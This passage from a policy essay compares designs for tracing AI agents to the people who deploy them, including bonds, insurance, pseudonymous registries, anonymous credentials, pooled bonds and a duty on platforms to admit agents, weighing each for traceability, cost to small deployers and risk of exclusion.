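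CCJ reports that the increase was a compromise between the larger brokers' group, the American Trucking Associations and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who drive for themselves. It was therefore not simply a case of large firms excluding small ones. Established brokers may have welcomed fewer competitors, but independent truckers had reason to want a guarantee that they would be paid. Small shops might support a bond for agents for the same reason, even if it hurt small deployers.

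### Werbach's three tiers

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes bonds for some agents only, as the top tier of a registration system modelled on company law:

- **Basic registration** gives an agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can recognise it.
- **Standard registration** makes the agent a legal object with defined attributes and gives legal protections as a reason to sign up. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists the attributes as the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how independently it acts.
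- **Full registration** requires a surety bond, posted through a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that can hold and release money automatically), and a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read, for resolving disputes.

Werbach hopes that the records will help insurers price agents' risks, and that insurance will encourage registration without a government mandate. A hobbyist could then stop at basic registration, and a firm whose agents handle large sums could post a bond. Small deployers would be much better off than under the same requirement for everyone, unless shops began to require full registration for everything.

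The smart contract could change the cost considerably. If it must hold the full $75,000, the bond is in effect a cash deposit and costs the firm $6,000 a year in the earlier example. If it only records a surety's promise, a firm with strong credit pays $1,500. A smart contract that holds the money can pay a shop faster, but it still needs a reliable check of whether the agent ordered too much paper.

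Werbach also offers limited liability as an incentive to register. Courts could set it aside in cases of abuse, which is called piercing the corporate veil. Limited liability makes the judgment-proof problem worse, because it protects the deployer's other assets. If a deployer could get that protection at the standard tier, which requires no bond, people harmed by its agent might be worse off than if the deployer had never registered.

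### Buying insurance instead

A deployer might offer an insurance policy in place of a bond, and some insurers now sell suitable cover. Munich Re, Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker sell separate AI liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The policies have limits from $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. Another company, AIUC, both certifies and insures agents. The insurer CFC is adding explicit AI cover to some of its existing business policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

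The cheapest of these policies cost less than the $1,500 bond and cover far larger losses. But a shop would have to check each policy's exclusions, because one that doesn't cover fraud by the deployer would be a poor substitute for a bond.

Ordinary business insurance is becoming less dependable as cover for AI agents. Until recently many policies didn't mention AI, so a firm could argue that they covered its agent's mistakes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, issued optional general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have moved from discussing such exclusions to using them. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are responding in different and sometimes inconsistent ways, with some clarifying their cover and others removing it. A small firm that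 renews its usual policy without reading the changes could lose cover for its agent.

These exclusions apply to open and closed models alike. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code. That would include both Qwen running on a firm's own machines and Claude used as a paid service.

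It is less clear whether open-weight deployers can buy the new AI policies on equal terms. The low starting premiums suggest that insurers want small customers. But an insurer that has to judge an agent's safety faces the same difficulty as an assessor, because the deployer can change the model or its instructions at any time. The insurer may find it easier to cover many firms that use the same well-known provider, because it can study that provider's record once.

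That preference could be a mistake. If the provider releases a faulty update, all of those firms might claim in the same week. An open-weight deployer can keep the same version of its model for a year and let the insurer test it, which a firm that rents a closed model may be unable to promise. Insurers may come to value this, but a deployer that needs cover next month to keep its customers can't wait until they do.

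## Which designs keep traceability and limit exclusion?

The most promising arrangement would let agents read web pages without identifying anyone, and require a traceable pseudonym only for purchases and risky actions. Small deployers could get that pseudonym cheaply where the state already offers digital identities. Large platforms could still refuse small deployers' agents for commercial reasons, so those deployers would also need a legal right of access.

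Four questions help to compare designs: what a victim can trace, what a small deployer has to pay or do, who can refuse an agent, and how people might abuse the system. A design can do well on tracing and badly on cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, recommends that cloud platforms tie an agent's credentials to a trusted environment, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. But if shops accepted only these credentials, a hobbyist who runs her agent at home would have to rent a server.

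### A different pseudonym for each shop

The proposal that Hadfield and colleagues published in August 2026 relies on pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. "Pairwise" means that each shop sees a different identifier for the same agent. For the hobbyist, the system might work like this:

1. She registers her agent with an independent registry, which checks who she is and links the agent to her.
2. The agent shows one identifier to the stationery shop and another to the pharmacy. Neither contains her name, and the shops can't match their records by comparing identifiers.
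3. Each shop decides whether to check nothing, to confirm only that the identifier is genuine, or to ask for proof of her authorisation as well.
4. If the agent causes harm, the shop uses legal process to get her name. Until then, a neutral third party can hold the link between the identifier and the name.

In step 3, the agent could prove a single fact, such as its authority to spend $500, without revealing anything else. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a way to ease the conflict between privacy and accountability, but warns that it is hard to fit into existing identity standards and regulations.

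Step 4 is not fully settled, because Hadfield and colleagues also write that shops could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry. The pseudonym gives her little privacy if the registry names her to any shop that asks, but a shop that needs a court order won't pursue a $40 loss. A registry could avoid part of this problem by forwarding the shop's complaint to her without revealing her name.

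Shops also need a way to keep out people who misbehave. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that platforms can't ban a person under China's scheme, because she can link a new agent and return. A registry could give each person one identifier per shop, however many agents she runs. The shop could then ban her permanently without learning her name, though she could still misbehave at other shops.

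### How far to trust the registry

The registry's operator knows the person behind every pseudonym. It could accept forged documents, lose its records to hackers, or sell names. If shops check identifiers with the registry on every visit, the operator also learns where each agent shops. A large AI provider that ran the registry could study its smaller competitors' customers.

China's split record limits this danger, because a hacker who breaks into one of the two bodies can't connect any agent to a name. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to go first to the State Information Center, a government data agency, and then to the Ministry of Public Security. But both bodies belong to the same state, which can compel them, and no single body can combine their logs to check for abuse.

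A cryptographic version could keep each name encrypted until, say, three of five independent bodies agreed to reveal it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that this would resist abuse better. But it would be harder to run, and a victim with a valid court order might have to wait if only two bodies were available.

Neither version stops a fraudster from paying someone else to register, and the people who built the Chinese scheme expect a black market in verified accounts.

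The number of registries matters as much as their honesty. A single registry can raise its fees, and a deployer it refuses has nowhere else to go. If there are twenty, a fraudster removed from one can sign up with another. The registries could share a list of removals, but then a mistaken removal would shut an honest deployer out of all of them, just as if there were only one. Hadfield and colleagues don't say how many registries there should be.

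### Vetted but anonymous

Eric Rescorla, who questioned the purpose of signed requests at the Montréal standards meeting, has since proposed an alternative with Richard Barnes of Cisco. *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, which they submitted to the IETF in April 2026, would show a site that somebody has vetted a visiting agent, but not whose agent it is. For the ten-person firm, the steps would be:

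1. The firm registers with a vetting body, which checks that it meets a published policy. The policy might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
2. The vetting body signs a statement that the firm has passed, and the firm's software stores it.
3. When the agent first visits a shop, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that it holds a valid statement without revealing the statement itself.
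4. The proof includes a number that depends on the shop's web address and the current period, such as a day. The number comes out the same each time, so the shop notices if the firm tries to use one statement twice in that period.
5. The shop's token service gives the agent a credential for a limited number of requests, say 500. The shop can't link these requests to one another or to the firm, but it can block the agent once it exceeds the limit.

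The April version of the IETF draft calls the vetting body the "attester" and the shop's token service the "issuer", although "issuer" usually means the body that checks applicants. The July revision renames them "anchor" and "moderator". Rescorla and Barnes describe the system as a work in progress that has had little security analysis.

If one body had vetted both Perplexity and OpenAI, Amazon couldn't use this system to refuse Perplexity's agent and admit OpenAI's. But the same anonymity prevents a shop from banning one troublesome agent or auditing what it did. Nobody can trace the agent through its credential afterwards, even if the shop and the vetting body compare records. The system therefore suits browsing better than buying, where a card number and delivery address usually reveal the customer anyway. Shops may still recognise an agent by its internet address.

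A shop can refuse everyone vetted by a particular body, so the protection against exclusion works best if large and small deployers use the same vetting bodies. But a large provider has little reason to share one with hobbyists.

Cost could also be a problem. Rescorla and Barnes want each bot to need only a few credentials. If shops were split among five vetting bodies that each charged $100, the ten-person firm would pay $500, or $2.50 for each of its two hundred offices. The hobbyist would also pay $500 for her own credentials. A lower fee would help her but also let fraudsters collect credentials more cheaply.

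### Cutting off an agent without knowing whose it is

The July revision builds on a system that gives shops back some control. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a credential that the site replaces after each use, with a higher or lower allowance depending on how the agent behaved. The site can shut out a misbehaving agent by withholding the replacement, without learning whose agent it is.

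A fraudster can get around this by collecting several endorsements, which are signed statements from vetting bodies. If he can send 20 harmful requests with each one before a site reacts, he can send 100 with five.

Mozilla (2026) describes a similar system called PACT, in which any website with enough evidence about a person, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, could vouch for her. The hobbyist's agent could carry credentials she had earned through her ordinary accounts, so she might pay nothing extra. Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are also involved in PACT. Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that the system was not yet running at the end of July.

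PACT hides which website vouched for a visitor, so a site has to give all newcomers the same allowance, even if the evidence for some of them is weak. A cautious site might therefore accept only the strictest sources. Mozilla acknowledges that this could create new gatekeepers, and proposes privacy-protecting statistics to show sites how much abuse comes from each source.

The blog rud.is (2026) objects that the companies behind PACT haven't settled who may vouch for visitors. It also expects optional tokens to become compulsory gradually, as sites treat visitors without them with a little more suspicion. It calls for many independent issuers, a right of appeal and a promise never to penalise visitors who have no token. That promise would be hard to enforce, because speeding up visits for token holders makes everyone else's visits slower by comparison.

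### Asking for more when more is at stake

Under a tiered rule, the hobbyist's agent could browse freely, show a pseudonym for a $40 order and prove her authorisation for a $5,000 payment. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* presents the underlying choice as whether a service records an agent's identity once per session, at every request, for every message or not at all. More frequent records make harm easier to trace, but they also make an agent's movements easier to follow.

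The main weakness of price tiers is that small actions add up. A fraudster could place a $90 order at each of 1,000 shops and steal $90,000 without reaching any shop's $100 threshold. Pairwise identifiers make this harder to detect, because the shops can't see that the orders came from the same person. The registry could total the orders only if shops reported every purchase, which would give it the shopping history that the identifiers were meant to hide.

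Price is also a poor guide to some dangers, since an agent can break into a shop's systems without buying anything. The tiers would have to depend on what an agent tries to do as well as how much it spends.

### Exempting personal agents

A law could exempt people who run an agent only for themselves, perhaps with a limit of $500 in purchases a month. This would spare hobbyists any paperwork, and it is well justified because an agent's records can reveal its owner's illnesses, travel and friendships.

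But fraudsters could abuse this exemption by posing as many different hobbyists, much as robocallers used exempt small carriers. Shops may also refuse exempt agents, because exempting hobbyists from identifying themselves doesn't require anyone to serve them.

An anonymous credential could solve part of this problem. If a vetting body issued one personal-use credential per person, the shop could enforce the limit without knowing her name. She would have to prove her identity once, to the vetting body, so the exemption would then require some paperwork.

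### A free public check

Where people have digital IDs, a government can publish the key that lets any registry check them automatically. Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* (Centre for the Governance of AI) that this is the only part of the system that clearly needs government involvement. Chan thinks companies have good reasons to build most of the rest, because people will use agents more if they can control them and websites will deal with them.

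A government could go further and run a free registry itself. This would help hobbyists most, because commercial registries have the least reason to serve them. Donors could instead fund a non-profit registry, as they do for Let's Encrypt, though it would need more money where people lack digital IDs.

A public registry could enable surveillance, because it would give the government a list of who runs agents, and shops' queries could show where those agents go. Chan notes that people may avoid government systems for this reason. The government could also use the registry to silence people. Registration in China's scheme is voluntary under current law, but authorised agencies can have all of a person's agents cut off from services that check credentials. The scheme's builders have not settled which agencies may request this or how the person could appeal.

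If a government checked IDs but left private bodies to keep the registries, it would hold much less information. The hobbyist would still need one of those bodies to accept her.

### Competing issuers

Mutual recognition would prevent a single issuer from controlling the market. A shop that accepted one approved issuer would have to accept them all, so the ten-person firm could choose the cheapest and still reach every shop.

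But fraudsters would also choose their issuer, and they would pick the one with the weakest checks. If nine issuers examine passports carefully and the tenth accepts a blurry photograph, a fraudster only has to pass the tenth's check. A regulator could audit issuers and remove bad ones, but its fixed requirements might drive out the small issuers most willing to deal with hobbyists.

Abuse statistics would help, but they can be unfair to small issuers. An issuer with 20 customers, one of them a fraudster, has a fraud rate of 5%, while an issuer with 100,000 customers, 1,000 of them fraudsters, has a rate of 1%. A shop that ranked issuers by these rates would drop the small one because of a single customer.

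Recognizing agent identities across borders is harder still. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* predicts that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that this will split agents into separate markets. An American shop might then turn away a foreign hobbyist because it could not find her after a dispute.

### Sharing a bond

Small deployers could share a bond. In a hypothetical example, 100 firms buy a $750,000 bond together, with up to $75,000 available for claims against any one firm. At a 2% premium, each pays $150 a year instead of the $1,500 it would pay for its own $75,000 bond. A surety might also accept a firm with weak credit if the other members promised to cover its debts.

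The shared bond works only if few members fail at once. If 40 of them ran the same open-weight model and a flaw in it led each to cause $75,000 of damage, the claims would total $3 million, and the bond would cover only a quarter of that. Careful members would also pay for careless ones, so the group would want to inspect applicants, and it might turn away the new firms that most need the bond.

The group would also need reliable records to know which member's agent had caused a loss.

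### A duty to admit

None of these designs requires a marketplace to admit an agent that competes with its own assistant. Even under the system that Schlesinger and colleagues describe, a valid credential doesn't entitle its holder to enter. A duty not to discriminate, such as the one in the AI AGENT Act, could require large platforms to give agents with equivalent credentials the same access, unless a specific agent had caused harm.

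Platforms would object that they need to act on suspicions they can't yet prove. OpenAI's agents looked like ordinary customers when they entered Hugging Face, and a company that had to justify every refusal might hesitate to block such agents. But if a platform may refuse any agent it calls suspicious, the duty means little. As a compromise, a platform might be allowed to block an agent immediately but have to produce evidence within a week or restore limited access.

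Regulators could look for discrimination by sending test agents. Chan suggests that consumer protection agencies test whether agent systems work with one another and treat different agents fairly. An agency might send a marketplace 100 orders under a large provider's credential and 100 identical orders under an unknown firm's. If the marketplace accepted 98 of the first group and 40 of the second, it would need to explain the difference.

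Chan doesn't think the evidence yet justifies much more than monitoring, but would consider regulation if companies began to favour certain agents. Meta's exclusion of competing assistants from WhatsApp seems close to what Chan had in mind, and is a reason to go beyond monitoring for platforms of that size.

### Two combinations for the three deployers

One workable combination is anonymous browsing and pseudonymous buying, with several registries that check people against official records. The hobbyist would register once and use her pseudonyms at every shop. If her country has digital IDs, registration might take ten minutes and cost nothing. Otherwise, someone would have to examine her documents, and she would probably have to pay.

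The ten-person firm could register itself as the responsible party and keep its own record of which office each agent serves. If the registry required all two hundred offices to be registered, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 33 hours. The large provider could automate this work for its subscribers, many of whom have already given it their names and card details. Its remaining advantage would be hours of work instead of hundreds of dollars per customer.

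The other combination pairs a capped exemption for personal agents with a shared bond for businesses. The hobbyist would carry an anonymous personal-use credential and stay below a monthly spending limit. The ten-person firm would register and pay $150 a year towards the shared bond, or 75 cents per office. The large provider would buy its own bond, in proportion to its sales.

The exemption would protect the hobbyist's privacy better, but if her agent harmed a shop, the shop could not trace her through the agent's credential, and the bond would not cover her. Shops would therefore have more reason to refuse her agent than if she had a traceable pseudonym. The pseudonym seems the better choice for a shopping agent, and firms that handle large sums could add the shared bond. An agent that only reads public pages needs neither the pseudonym nor the bond.

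All three deployers would still depend on a duty to admit, but to different degrees. The large provider can negotiate with a marketplace or sue it, while the ten-person firm would struggle to do either. The hobbyist might never find out why the marketplace refused her agent.

| Design | What a victim can trace | Cost to a small deployer | Who can refuse | Main route for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
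| Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers | The registered person, usually through legal process | One identity check; little more if automatic | Registries and shops | Front men; registries that leak or sell names |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | Nobody, through the credential | Perhaps $100 per vetting body | Vetting bodies; shops, but only by refusing a whole vetting body | Fraudsters collect several credentials |
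| Requirements that grow with the stakes | More as the risk rises | Little for low-risk actions | Shops, at each level | Many small frauds below the threshold |
| Personal-use exemption | Usually nobody | Nothing, or one check for an anonymous credential | Shops | Fraudsters pose as many hobbyists |
| Free public registration | The registered person | Close to nothing where digital IDs exist | The state and shops | Surveillance and political cut-offs |
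| Competing issuers with mutual recognition | The person whom the issuer checked | Lower fees through competition | Individual issuers; shops can't reject an approved one | Fraudsters choose the laxest issuer |
| Pooled bond | Depends on the group's records | $150 a year in the example | The group and its surety | Careless members rely on the others' money |
| Duty on gatekeepers to admit | Depends on the credential | No fee, but disputes take time | Large platforms, with evidence | Platforms invent security reasons; dangerous agents exploit the right of entry |
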